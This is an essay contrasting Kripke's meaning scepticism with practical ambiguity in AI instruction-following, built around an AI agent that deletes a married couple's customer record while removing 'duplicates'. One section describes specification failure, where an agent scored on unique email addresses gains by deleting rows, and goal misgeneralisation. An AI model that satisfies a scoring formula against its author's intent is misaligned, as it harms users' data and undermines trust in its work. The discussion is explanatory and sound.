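# Meaning scepticism and practical ambiguity in AI instruction-following: how to tell them apart

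## Two questions about an instruction that was not followed as meant

Meaning scepticism is the view in philosophy of language that no fact about a speaker settles what the speaker means by a word. The American philosopher Saul Kripke made the best-known argument for it in 1982, in a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Practical ambiguity is the more everyday problem of an instruction that people can take in more than one way, when whoever receives it has to act on one reading. AI systems now take instructions in plain language and learn tasks from examples, and some writers describe their mistakes in Kripke's terms. Whether that description fits depends on which question we ask about the mistake.

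Suppose a small business keeps a table of customers and tells an AI agent (a language model that can run commands as well as write text) to "remove the duplicate records". The agent deletes every row that shares an email address with an earlier row, but the user meant rows identical in every field. One married couple had signed up with the same email address, so the second spouse's details are gone.

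The agent chose badly here, but it did not misuse English. *Data Cleaning of Data Streams* (2025) defines a duplicate narrowly as several rows with the same values throughout, and more broadly as the same information about one entity held twice in a table under different keys. Two rows that differ only in their key might be one observation entered twice or two observations that happen to look alike, depending on the field of application. Matching on email addresses roughly approximates the broader definition by using the address to identify a person.

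### What will the agent do?

The first question is predictive, and concerns which reading of an instruction or training signal a given system will act on. Here, it is what this agent will treat as a duplicate, and what would change that.

To answer it by measurement, the user could copy the table, plant some rows that the candidate definitions sort differently (an exact copy, a couple with one email address, one person entered twice with the name misspelt), run the agent twenty times and count how often each kind of row disappears. Spreafico, Tassini and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Lost in the Pipeline*. They took 100 rows of American real-estate data, planted exact duplicates and inexact ones with typing errors, and asked seven models in one short line to deduplicate the result. The models, mostly from 2024, found exact copies but almost never the inexact ones, which is the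 opposite tendency from the agent in the example. The count alone doesn't show whether a model that missed a misspelt row took "duplicate" narrowly or failed to spot the row. A second run, with an instruction that names near-copies, would help to separate the two.

The other kind of answer is a clearer instruction, such as "delete a row only if it matches an earlier row in every field". Wording can greatly affect the result. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) gave coding models 378 short Python exercises, once with the original descriptions and once with descriptions rewritten to be ambiguous. On a single attempt, GPT-4.1-mini passed the tests for about 76% of the exercises with the original descriptions and 36% with the ambiguous ones, though the tests were the same.

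However, adding more words to a prompt does not always improve it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports an experiment with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse. Choosing a sentence that will work therefore also requires measurement.

### What made the word mean that?

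The second question is much stranger: in virtue of what did the user's word "duplicate" mean *duplicate*?

A rival meaning of "duplicate" could cover rows identical in every field until midnight tomorrow, and after that rows with the same postcode. Everything the user has done with the word fits this meaning exactly as well as the ordinary one. So what makes it true that the user meant the ordinary one? Kripke's own examples have this form. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, retells the one about "tabair", a word for any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair that is. The most famous example uses "quus", a function that gives the sum of two numbers when both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

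The constitutive question is what fact, if any, makes it true that a person or system means one thing, or follows one rule, rather than another. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) describes its topic as "the possibility of meaning, not our knowledge of it".

One could reply that the user had a definition in mind, namely "identical in every field". That is a good reply to the agent, and a clearer instruction can settle the predictive question. But the definition doesn't answer the constitutive question, because the user has applied "identical" and "field" only a finite number of times, and each word has unusual interpretations that also fit those uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Kripke's sceptic making the same argument against anyone who claims to have a rule engraved on the mind.

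An answer would be a theory of meaning that identifies the fact and shows how it picks out the right things, so that "duplicate" applies to exact copies and not to records that only share a postcode, in future cases as well as present ones. The two candidates that philosophers have discussed most are the speaker's dispositions (what she would do with the word in actual or hypothetical circumstances) and a basic state of meaning something, which no other kind of fact explains. Kripke's own proposal gives up the search for such a fact. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains it, we may legitimately say that a speaker means green by "green" if we observe, in enough cases, that her use agrees with ours. The owner of a damaged customer table is not looking for any of these answers.

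Philosophers use "constitutive" in two ways. Boghossian applies it to Kripke's problem, which is the sense defined above. Dodd (2023), in *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, calls Kripke's problem the "relevance question". Following the philosopher Crispin Wright, he reserves "constitutive" for the further question of what determines that the rule "add 2" requires 1002 after 1000, once it is settled that someone is following that rule.

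### Where a task enters the system

So far the agent has received its task as a typed sentence. A task can reach an AI system at three points, of which this is the last, and the couple's row could have been lost at any of them.

At the earliest point, someone writes an objective or reward, a formula that scores outcomes. A training or search procedure then looks for behaviour that scores highly. Suppose the developer of the cleaning agent scored it by the share of email addresses that appear only once in the finished table. Deleting the second spouse's row raises the score. The formula was unambiguous, and the computer applied it exactly as written. Behaviour like this, which satisfies a written objective or reward but is not what its author wanted, is usually called a specification failure.

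A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Training on examples changes those numbers a little at a time until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Suppose the examples are ten thousand tables, before and after careful staff cleaned them, and in all of them any two rows with the same email address also matched in every other field. Then "delete rows with a repeated email address" and "delete rows identical in every field" both fit every example perfectly. What the network does when given a table in which a married couple shares an email address depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever in its architecture, training method or data format makes it settle on one function among those that fit. Researchers speak of goal misgeneralisation when a system trained on a correct objective performs competently in new situations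 but pursues a different goal that fitted the training cases equally well.

The user types the instruction after the network has been trained. In an ordinary exchange the network's weights no longer change, and the output depends on those weights, the user's words and whatever else the model receives with them, such as the column headings, earlier messages or standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The problem at this stage is the everyday ambiguity of "duplicate".

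An agent in use today has typically been through all three. The deleted row looks the same whichever one caused the deletion. Depending on the cause, the fix is to change the formula, add training tables that contain couples, or write a clearer sentence.

### Readings, and what could decide between them

A *reading* of an instruction, objective or set of examples is an interpretation that settles what counts as carrying it out. "Same email address" and "identical in every field" are two readings of the user's instruction. The *intended reading* is the one the person who gave the instruction or wrote the objective had in mind.

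Richter and Papadakis make this precise for computer programs. A task description *d* has a set of feasible interpretations, *I(d)* = {*P*₁, *P*₂, …}, where each interpretation is a program and the intended program *P*\* is one of them. They treat two programs as the same interpretation if both give the same output on every test input. One of their exercises asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the developer's tests required the largest whole number. Both readings are plausible, and the description alone does not favour the developer's.

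A related scheme from the AI laboratory DeepMind, summarised in Analytics India Magazine, separates the ideal specification (the designer's wishes), the design specification (the blueprint used to build the system) and the revealed specification (the system's behaviour). The predictive question concerns the behaviour and how to bring it into line with the wishes. The constitutive question can apply even to the wishes themselves: what makes the user's wish a wish about identical rows?

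The most important distinction is between *ordinary underdetermination* and *indeterminacy*. In ordinary underdetermination, the available evidence fits several hypotheses, but further facts exist that would decide between them. The maximum-value exercise is an example for anyone who has not yet seen the developer's tests, as is the cleaning agent for an observer who has only watched it work on tables without couples. In indeterminacy, no fact, known or unknown, decides between the hypotheses, so no further information could settle the question.

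Intentions can be incomplete, which blurs the distinction a little. The user may never have thought about two rows that differ only by a stray space after the surname. If the agent asks, she may decide on the spot, and perhaps nothing about her the day before had settled the matter. But this is a small gap in one intention, and she can fill it by deciding. Kripke's sceptic claims that nothing about her settles what she meant in any case, even for rows that are exact copies.

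### Why people run the questions together

People usually illustrate both questions with the same picture, a finite record that fits many rules. In philosophy, the record is a speaker's past sums, none with a number above 56, which fit "plus" and "quus" equally well. In machine learning, it is a training set, which fits the function the engineers wanted and infinitely many others.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue that a language model's training distribution "plays the role of the finite history of use" in Kripke's argument. They conclude that success on the observed examples, or on any finite batch of further tests, does not by itself establish that the model has acquired the rule. The same worry applies to clustering programs by their behaviour on test inputs, since two programs that agree on every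 test so far may differ on the next one. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) goes further, arguing that any rule or goal is open to an infinite, or at least unspecifiable, number of interpretations, so an advanced machine may find one that is valid but unwelcome. It calls this "a practical demonstration" of a central finding of Wittgenstein's later work.

The verb "mean" adds to the confusion because it can be used to ask either question. "What did the user mean by 'duplicate'?" is normally a request for information that the user can supply in a few words. A philosopher can use the same words to ask what makes it true that she meant that.

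The question is whether specification failures and goal misgeneralisation are quus-like or ordinary. If they are quus-like, no fact about the developer, the formula, the training tables or the network determines which rule was in play, and more data, more tests and clearer sentences do not solve the basic problem. If they are ordinary, there are facts that would determine the rule, and those remedies are the right ones. Both views have some appeal. However many tables the developer adds, some will always remain untried, yet a single table with one married couple in it would have exposed the email rule before it did any damage.

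The verdict can also differ between a formula, a set of training examples and a typed instruction. The formula's scores depend only on what it specifies, not on what its author wanted. The examples come without a statement of the rule behind them. The instruction comes from a person the agent could have asked what they meant.

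## What Kripke's sceptic asks, and what he grants

An observer who has only seen the cleaning agent work on tables without couples can learn more by giving it a table with a couple. Kripke's sceptic grants his opponent every such observation in advance, but claims that nothing in them, or anywhere else, settles what a speaker means.

The argument comes from Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), but Kripke did not present it as his own view. The chapter *Wittgenstein and meaning* quotes him saying that he was not trying to speak for himself, and Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, opens with Kripke's description of the argument as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke". Philosophers therefore often credit it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein", or "Kripkenstein". According to Verheggen, almost all the early commentators thought that Kripke had misread Wittgenstein. A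 second wave of commentators set that dispute aside, because many philosophers thought the problem needed an answer regardless of who had thought of it.

### From one sum to all of meaning

Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and 57 stands in for it.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic tells her she should have said 5.

The sceptic accepts Jones's arithmetic. He suggests that when she used "plus" in the past she meant quus (or quaddition), which gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition, so if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she ought to say 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is arithmetically correct because it is the sum of the two numbers, but it is correct as a use of Jones's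 language only if her "+" stands for addition, which is what the sceptic disputes.

Jones can't reply that she decided long ago to answer 125, because she had never faced this question before. She will want to say that she is applying the same function as before. But Kripke asks, in a passage that Sider quotes, "who is to say what function this was?"

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But it is logically possible, so if it is false, some fact about Jones's past must make it false. The sceptic asks her to name that fact.

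The sceptic then makes Jones's task as easy as he can. She may remember everything she ever did with the word "plus" and everything that went through her mind, and she reasons faultlessly. She may cite any sort of fact, including private facts about her mental life that no observer could check. He even lets her assume at first that she knows what she means by "plus" today, since otherwise they could not hold a conversation.

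These concessions give the argument its force, as Wright (1984) explains in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*. Any facts about what a speaker meant in the past would have to lie in her behaviour or mental history, so we imagine that she knows everything about both. If she still can't justify the claim that she meant addition, there was no such fact to know. Kripke's sceptic therefore denies that the fact exists, whereas a sceptic about memory or other minds argues that we lack the ability to know the facts.

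So far the conclusion covers only the past. Wright also spells out the step to the present, which Kripke treats briefly. Tomorrow Jones will remember perfectly everything that is true of her today. The argument will apply again then, so she will be unable to justify any claim about what she meant today. It follows that nothing true of her today justifies such a claim, and nobody else is better placed to justify one. Jones therefore can no longer assume that she knows what she means now, as the sceptic allowed her to at the start. The same reasoning applies to any speaker and any word.

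Yablo (2011), in *The Kripkenstein Paradox*, compares the sceptic's question with two older puzzles. Hume asked why the future should resemble the past. Nelson Goodman asked why we should expect emeralds to stay green rather than "grue", where a thing is grue if it is green before some date and blue from then on. Kripke's sceptic asks why the word "green", as someone used it, was not true of grue things all along.

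Most philosophers follow Boghossian in taking the sceptic's doubt to be metaphysical. On this reading, the sceptic doubts that there is a fact about what Jones means, and the questions about what she can justify only dramatise that doubt. Hannah Ginsborg disagrees. As Verheggen summarises her reading, the sceptic first challenges Jones's knowledge that "125" is the right way to go on from her earlier uses of "plus". If Jones doesn't know that, she doesn't understand "plus", and so means nothing by it. Ginsborg thinks that Jones can know how to go on without first knowing what she meant, and that this answers the sceptic. Alexander Miller defends the standard reading against her. Their dispute affects what would count as a good reply, but on both readings the sceptic concludes that there is no such thing as meaning, and collecting more observations would not help Jones.

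### What an answer has to do

Kripke sets two conditions on an answer. The first is that the fact Jones cites must pick out addition rather than quaddition, and so settle the right answer to every addition problem, including those she will never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensionality condition. Few philosophers dispute it, since a word that could not be misapplied would have no meaning.

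The fact must also show why Jones is justified in answering 125. Otherwise, her answer would be what Kripke calls "an unjustified leap in the dark", even if it happened to be right.

Commentators agree much less about this second condition. Many take it to mean that meaning is *normative*, so that if Jones means addition by "plus", she ought to answer 125, whatever she would in fact say. On the strongest version, speakers have obligations to use words in line with their meanings. Daniel Whiting defends a milder version in which other considerations can outweigh these obligations. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss have all argued against the idea that meaning is normative. Boghossian gave one of the clearest formulations of the idea in a 1989 paper, but was criticising it by 2005. If someone calls a blue car green as a joke, she has said something false, given what "green"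 means. A critic can accept this and still deny that she has broken any duty arising from the word's meaning.

Other readings of the second condition avoid talk of duties. Martin Kusch takes it to require that Jones's state of meaning guide her answer, and that she can appeal to that state to defend what she said. José Zalabardo takes it to require that she consciously engage with the facts that make the answer right. Wright thinks an answer to the sceptic must explain how people can effortlessly, and usually correctly, know what they mean, even though what they mean also has to fit things they will say in situations they have never considered.

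Someone who finds all of these demands excessive still faces the sceptic's challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the extensionality condition alone raises the question of what makes some uses of a word right and others wrong.

Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, thinks the puzzle has lasted so long because two of the requirements on an answer draw on different standpoints. The idea that meaning guides us is convincing when I consider my own case, because I feel guided by what "plus" means as I add two numbers. The idea that people can misuse a word they understand is convincing when we watch others, as when somebody forgets to carry a digit and we say that she made a mistake. Lawson observes that Kripke tends to write "I" when he argues for guidance, and "we" or "some people" when he argues for error. Her diagnosis helps explain why a proposal that accounts well for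 one requirement tends to look weak on the other, though it does not refute the sceptic.

### Why another rule doesn't settle it

Jones may object that she learned addition as a procedure, not by extrapolating from examples. The procedure for adding *x* and *y* is to count out *x* marbles in one heap and *y* in another, push the heaps together, and count the result.

The sceptic now asks what Jones meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone formed the heap by joining two others, one of which held 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. Everything Jones has counted so far also fits quounting. If she explains "count" with a further rule, the sceptic will reinterpret a word in that rule.

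Kripke makes the same point about colour. Suppose Jones keeps a mental image of green as a sample and applies "green" to whatever matches it. The image is also an image of something grue, so perhaps it was directing her towards grue things. She could stipulate that "green" applies only to things *of the same colour* as the sample. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan 1990) quotes the reply from page 20 of Kripke's book: the sceptic "can reinterpret 'same color' as same *schmolor*". Kripke leaves the definition of "schmolor" unfinished, but Wright explains that schmolor stands to grue and similar concepts as colour stands to green and blue. A leaf seen before the chosen date and a clear sky seen after it therefore have the same schmolor, so on the sceptic's reading Jones's stipulation requires her to call the sky "green".

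Wright gives Jones an even more explicit thought. She might remember telling herself that by "green" she did not mean any concept that continues to apply to an object only if the object changes colour at a particular time. This excludes grue only if by "colour" she meant colour. If she meant schmolor, an object that turns from green to blue on the date has not changed schmolor. It would also be a matter of luck whether she had ever had such a thought, and she takes herself to know what she meant by "green" whether or not she had.

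This explains why more detail does not help. Any finite number of remembered or imagined examples leaves infinitely many cases open. A general thought covers the remaining cases, but only if its words already have their ordinary meanings, which is what Jones was trying to establish. She could insist that she eventually reaches a rule nobody can interpret in a deviant way. The sceptic will then ask what makes that rule different from the others.

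### Dispositions

Jones might do better to point to her dispositions instead of citing rules. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and Jones may likewise be disposed to give sums that nobody has asked her for. On the simplest such theory, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked for *x* + *y*. This theory rules out quaddition as Kripke first defined it, since Jones would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her sooner.

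The sceptic only has to change his example. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them. His new function agrees with addition for every pair of numbers that she has any disposition to add, and gives 5 for all other pairs. Her dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition. Philosophers call this the finitude problem.

Kripke says we have no idea what Jones would say if she had a larger brain and a much longer life. She might go mad, or start to follow a quus-like rule. We could specify that the improved Jones carries out her present intentions about "+", but that assumes those intentions are about addition, which is the point in dispute.

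Simon Blackburn offered a better reply in 1984. He pointed out that ordinary dispositions already cover infinitely many cases. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, we can credit Jones with an extended disposition to repeat the procedures she already uses and so give the sum of numbers she could never reach.

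Boghossian replied in 2015, in a paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, that the two cases differ. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass. But to imagine Jones adding numbers of any size, we have to give her something like a brain the size of the universe, and facts about such a creature are not facts about Jones. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes that she has the ability to become world champion. The encyclopedia adds that Blackburn was not entitled to mention the "procedures" Jones uses, since using a procedure is already following a rule. Both objections seem right insofar as the theory must recover addition from Jones's own dispositions alone.

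Error is also a problem for the view that dispositions fix meaning. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry, and answers 28 when someone asks for 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, 28 is the right answer for the function she means, so we can't say, as we want to, that she means addition and has made a mistake.

Dispositional theorists naturally want to exclude answers that people give when something is interfering with them. Jared Warren made the most careful recent attempt in 2020, using conditions that don't mention meaning or intention. He counts a situation as normal if nothing inside or outside the speaker, such as exhaustion or drink, is disturbing her general cognitive functioning. On his account, Jones means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, she is stably disposed to reply with the sum. "Stably" means that as she meets more problems, the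 ratio of her other answers to her correct sums tends towards zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a speaker who meant a quus-like function, but reliably made the mistake of giving the sum, would have the same disposition as one who meant addition. She could be excluded only by writing into the definition of "normal" that the speaker means addition. This objection is less decisive than it looks, because Warren can say that no such speaker is possible, since anyone with that disposition thereby means addition. Readers who think that a speaker's meaning can always differ from the one her dispositions suggest will find the objection convincing, but whether it can is more or less the question at issue.

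Kripke himself gave most weight to normativity. He wanted to know what Jones *should* say, and a disposition only shows what she will say. Millikan quotes an example of his that makes this point without mentioning obligation. In it, Jones writes the sign "*" between two numbers, means nothing by it, and answers whatever comes into her head. If determinism is true, there is exactly one answer she would give for each pair of numbers, so her dispositions with "*" are as definite as her dispositions with "+". But none of her answers with "*" is right or wrong, so meaning something must involve more than having a definite disposition.

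Two replies are meant to supply the missing standard. Henry Jackman, whose paper Verheggen summarises, thinks Kripke attacked only theories that tie each word to its own set of dispositions. If we interpret all of a speaker's words together, in light of everything she says and does, we may have good reason to treat 28 as a slip.

Millikan looks to evolutionary history. Her example is the male hoverfly, which chases passing females. To intercept one, he turns 180 degrees away from her, minus about a tenth of the speed, in degrees per second, at which her image crosses his retina. He does the same for a dried pea or a flying block of wood. He very probably has no inner statement of this rule. But his turning mechanism spread through earlier generations partly because it made males conform to the rule and so reach females. Conforming to the rule is therefore the mechanism's purpose, in the sense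 in which a heart has a purpose. A fly that turns at the wrong angle fails to achieve that purpose, whatever he was disposed to do. Millikan holds that the purposes behind human meaning are also biological, although experience and learning can give rise to new ones.

This does distinguish what a creature does from what counts as success for it. But a sceptic can still propose a rule that differs from the hoverfly's only at speeds no ancestor encountered. Millikan then needs the simpler rule to be the one that explains why the mechanism spread, and the sceptic will ask why the rival rule doesn't explain it equally well.

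### Letting the world choose

Perhaps no fact about Jones is needed to settle whether Jones means addition or quaddition. Kripke had already rejected the suggestion that addition wins because it is the simpler hypothesis, but in 1983 David Lewis made a related proposal that does not depend on anyone's hypotheses. He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. Adding is also more uniform than quadding, which in his phrase "is worse by a disjunction". If a speaker's use of a word fits several candidates, the word refers to the most natural of them. Lewis already needed naturalness for his theory of scientific laws, so he did not invent it to answer the sceptic.

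Boghossian replied that he could see no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports an objection about knowledge, that Jones knows directly what she means by "+" and does not work it out from a theory about which properties are natural. This objection is weaker on the metaphysical reading of the argument, because the fact that makes it true that she means addition need not be the evidence she relies on. A more serious worry is that Jones contributes little to what she means beyond using the word, because the structure of reality determines the rest.

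James Shaw has recently defended a more modest version, which he finds in Wittgenstein. He replaces Lewis's natural properties with our everyday notions of regularity and sameness. As Verheggen describes it, Jones meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the good answers that she and other calculators have given. Shaw claims only that this identifies a fact, not that it meets the demand for justification. If addition is the more regular function, it is so whether or not Jones ever thinks about regularity. Shaw is therefore not citing a rule that she has to interpret, and this gives him a reply to the sceptic, who will no doubt want to reinterpret "regular" as he did "same colour".

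### Machines, images and abstract senses

Kripke also considers machines that embody a function, such as a pocket calculator or a neural network that has learned to add. One proposal is that Jones means the function such a machine computes. If "machine" refers to the program, the sceptic can give the program's instructions a deviant interpretation. If it refers to the physical object, that object can handle only finitely many numbers, and it can break. Suppose a wire melts and the calculator prints 5. We call this a malfunction because the designer wanted the sum. The device itself does not determine which of its outputs count as faults, so the explanation still depends on what a person intended.

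A special feeling also fails to settle what Jones means. Kripke imagines that she has a distinctive headache whenever she thinks of the plus sign, but the headache would not determine whether she should answer 125 or 5. An image has some content, but Wright notes that a mental image can do no more than a public picture of the same thing. If a colour card on the wall could be taken to stand for either green things or grue ones, so could a card she imagines.

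The German logician Gottlob Frege held that the meaning of a sign, which he called its sense, is an abstract object that exists independently of anyone's mind. On this view, the sense of "+" determines every sum, and nobody has to interpret it. Kripke allows that such an object might exist, but asks how Jones grasps it. Her mind is finite, and something in it has to make it true that she has grasped the sense of "plus" rather than the sense of "quus". Any image, formula or feeling she might cite is open to the objections above.

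### Meaning as a basic fact

Philosophers who take meaning addition to be a basic state of Jones are *non-reductionists*. Kripke admits that their position may in a sense be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate. He complains that it leaves the nature of the state mysterious, and that it is hard to see how a finite state of a finite mind could contain an answer to every addition problem and rule out a quus-like interpretation. Jones must also know about this state directly. Wright calls the state "infinitely fecund" because it has implications for an unlimited number of situations.

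Lawson does not think the mismatch between finite minds and infinite rules is a contradiction. To deal with any problem that comes up, Jones needs the capacity to carry out a process, and a process need not have all its results stored inside it. This seems to answer the worry about storage, but the sceptic can still ask which process she can carry out. In a footnote that Lawson discusses, Kripke says that even a mind holding the complete infinite table of sums would not be safe from the sceptic, because someone could interpret the table in a non-standard way. This suggests that the size of our minds is not the main difficulty.

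Defenders of basic meaning facts also think that Kripke dismissed such facts too quickly. Colin McGinn accused the sceptic of assuming without argument that meaning must reduce to something else. Boghossian similarly objected that Kripke needed to show that irreducible facts of meaning are inherently strange, and never did. John McDowell went further and rejected the picture behind the regress, in which whatever is in Jones's mind has meaning only once she interprets it. If understanding a word does not require an interpretation, the regress does not arise.

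It is still unclear how such a fact would guide anybody. It might settle which rule Jones follows without settling what that rule requires of her here, which Wright (2012) treats as a separate question. Boghossian argues that Jones would have to infer what the rule requires in the present case, but inference is itself a kind of rule-following, so she would need another rule to make the inference. Wright concludes that in the most basic cases we are not really guided by anything. Miller denies that any such inference is needed, and argues that Jones applies the rule immediately and can do so because other people have trained her in a practice of following rules of that kind.

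Non-reductionism is the most direct answer to the sceptic, because he asked for a fact and it supplies one. Its weakness is that it can seem almost uninformative about that fact. Some of its defenders want to say more. Verheggen, for example, argues that nobody could have a language or thoughts without interacting with a second person and with a world they share. She offers this as a requirement for meaning, not a definition of it.

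### The sceptical solution

Kripke thought all these candidates failed on the sceptic's terms, but he also thought it "insane and intolerable" to conclude that nobody means anything. In his sceptical solution, he concedes that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic asked for, then tries to show that our talk of meaning never depended on one. Hume had treated causation in a similar way.

The proposal is to ask when we are entitled to say "Jones means addition by 'plus'" and what we gain by saying it, instead of asking what would make it true. The test is whether Jones's use agrees with ours. It allows for errors, provided they look like slips in our own procedure rather than like answering "5" to 68 + 57. Knowing whether someone passes is useful because, for example, a customer buying five apples wants a grocer who will go on counting as the customer does. Because the test involves agreement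 with other people, Kripke concludes that there can be no private language.

Boghossian and others have argued that this solution is incoherent. Whether it is depends on how we deny that there are facts about meaning. One way is to treat every statement of the form "Jones means addition" as false but useful. We would then need a norm for when to make such statements, for instance only when Jones agrees with us. But the argument that rules out facts about meaning also rules out facts about whether anyone complies with a norm, so nobody could comply with this one.

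The other way is to hold that these statements are not meant to report facts. Even so, they must have correct and incorrect uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" This reports nothing, but we would ordinarily think it correct for him to say this only if he plans to write a fugue. A sceptic can suggest instead that it is correct if Glenn plans a fugue before a certain date, or a novel after it. Something has to rule out this second condition, and it is hard to see what could if there are no facts about meaning.

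Allan Gibbard, who has developed a theory of this second kind, compares claims about meaning with claims in ethics. Someone who says that being good consists in being pleasurable identifies goodness with a natural property, but is still making an ethical claim. Gibbard thinks that a claim about what meaning consists in could likewise identify a natural fact without being purely factual. It is still unclear whether this is enough, since his critics ask what gives such a claim a determinate meaning.

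Even if the charge succeeds, we still would not know which step of the original argument was wrong. Wright, who also doubts that the sceptical solution is coherent, stresses that the argument and the solution are independent. Someone who accepted the argument but rejected the solution would be left with the conclusion that Kripke found intolerable, and would have a strong reason to suspect one of the premises.

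George Wilson's reading avoids the charge, because Wilson thinks Kripke never denied that there are facts about meaning. He separates a basic sceptical conclusion, that no fact of the type the sceptic demanded makes Jones mean addition, from a radical one, that Jones means nothing. The radical conclusion follows from the basic one only if we accept what Wilson calls classical realism, the view that a speaker gives a word its meaning by first singling out a property and then adopting it as the standard for using the word. In his view, Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion but gives up classical realism, so he never reaches the radical one, and it can still be a plain fact that Jones means addition. Wilson thinks that such facts "get settled only over the course of time", as people go on using the word.

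Miller replies that this account of meaning is open to the sceptical challenge it was designed to avoid, and Michael Kremer replies that it risks collapsing into subjectivism. If what Jones means depends on future uses, a critic can fairly ask what makes those uses correct.

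## How to tell a question about meaning from a question about evidence

Goodman used the word "grue" to ask a question about evidence, and Kripke used it to ask one about meaning. Hacking's (1993) *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* begins from the passage in which Kripke separates the two questions. "Grue" applies to green things before a chosen date and to blue things from then on. Grass has been green so far, so it has also been grue. Goodman asks why we don't predict that grass will stay grue, and therefore turn blue on that date. Kripke asks who is to say that a speaker, Jones, didn't mean grue by "green" all along. If she did, from that date she should call the sky green and stop calling the grass green.

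Goodman's question is about the colour of grass, while Kripke's is about what a word means. Everyone who discusses Goodman's question understands both "green" and "grue", and when the date comes anyone can look at the grass. Suppose it is the colour it always was. Jones now knows that the grass is not grue. But if Kripke's sceptic is right, neither looking at the grass nor anything else settles whether "green", as she used it last week, applies to the grass or to the sky.

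Hacking calls Goodman's scepticism "outer-directed" and Kripke's "inner-directed", as Kowalenko reports in *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox*. He adds that anyone who really felt Kripke's doubt would be in anguish, because she wouldn't know what to expect, what to do or even how to feel. The owner of a damaged customer table feels annoyance rather than this anguish.

### Whether the two puzzles are one

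Kripke also thought the puzzles were connected, and suspected that nobody could seriously consider Goodman's problem without considering Wittgenstein's. Hilary Putnam pointed out the resemblance in his foreword to the fourth edition of Goodman's book and credited Catherine Elgin with the idea. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* criticises Kripke for drawing analogies with Quine, Goodman and Hume that sometimes look very much like identities, even though he also claims that Wittgenstein invented a new form of scepticism.

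Philosophers had known since Hume that a pattern can continue in more than one way. According to Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, Goodman's new contribution was an argument that no theory of evidence could favour the ordinary continuation. The argument relies on a second invented word, "bleen", for things that are blue before the date and green from then on. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before the date and bleen from then on. If we objected that grue is artificial because its definition mentions a date, she could make the same objection to green, and she could match any other argument for green with an equivalent one for grue.

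Kowalenko builds the same symmetry for arithmetic. He changes quus so that it subtracts large numbers instead of giving 5, and pairs it with "quinus", which subtracts small numbers and adds large ones. Someone who learned these two functions first would define plus as quus for small numbers and quinus for large ones.

He argues that Goodman's puzzle and Kripke's are both instances of a more general one from Putnam. For example, a few sentences might use "taller" to rank Joe above Peter and Peter above Carol. They are true if the names refer to three people of the right heights, but also if the names refer to Everest, Kilimanjaro and Mont Blanc and "taller" means "higher". Putnam proved that, in any language with a certain standard logical structure, one can change what words refer to throughout the language without changing the truth value of any sentence. Nothing we notice, say or do then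 picks out what the words ordinarily refer to.

If Kowalenko is right, nobody can solve one of these puzzles by assuming an answer to another. He thinks Millikan does this, because her appeal to biological purposes assumes that some properties are natural and that grue is not one of them.

However, the three puzzles fit together less neatly than he suggests. If we reassign words in Putnam's way, "68 + 57 = 125" stays true, and Jones is right to say it. But Kripke's sceptic reinterprets "plus" while keeping the usual meanings of "5" and "125", so he tells her she should have said 5.

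How much of the language someone reinterprets matters a good deal. Norton argues that in ordinary circumstances the symmetry between green and grue fails, because other facts distinguish them. For example, an emerald that stayed grue would have to start reflecting a different wavelength of light on the date in grue's definition, and nothing we know about emeralds would cause that. Someone could restore the symmetry by reinterpreting all of science, including "wavelength". But then we can't rule out that the two descriptions state the same facts in different notation, and nobody could express any difference that remained.

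Sydney Shoemaker had raised a related objection in 1975. After the date, a speaker with a fully reinterpreted language would see no reason to stop calling emeralds "grue". He concluded that her word can't be the one that generated the puzzle, which needs two conflicting predictions. Kowalenko replies that what she would say is irrelevant, because an emerald still can't be both green and grue after the date. This reply seems to assume that we can compare her "grue" with ours, which a complete reinterpretation puts in doubt.

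Either way, reinterpreting the entire language poses no risk to the business with the customer table, because it only redescribes the same deletions. A different reading of "duplicate" matters to the owner only if it leads the agent to delete different rows. The email reading does, but it reinterprets only one word, and many facts could show which interpretation the agent was using.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

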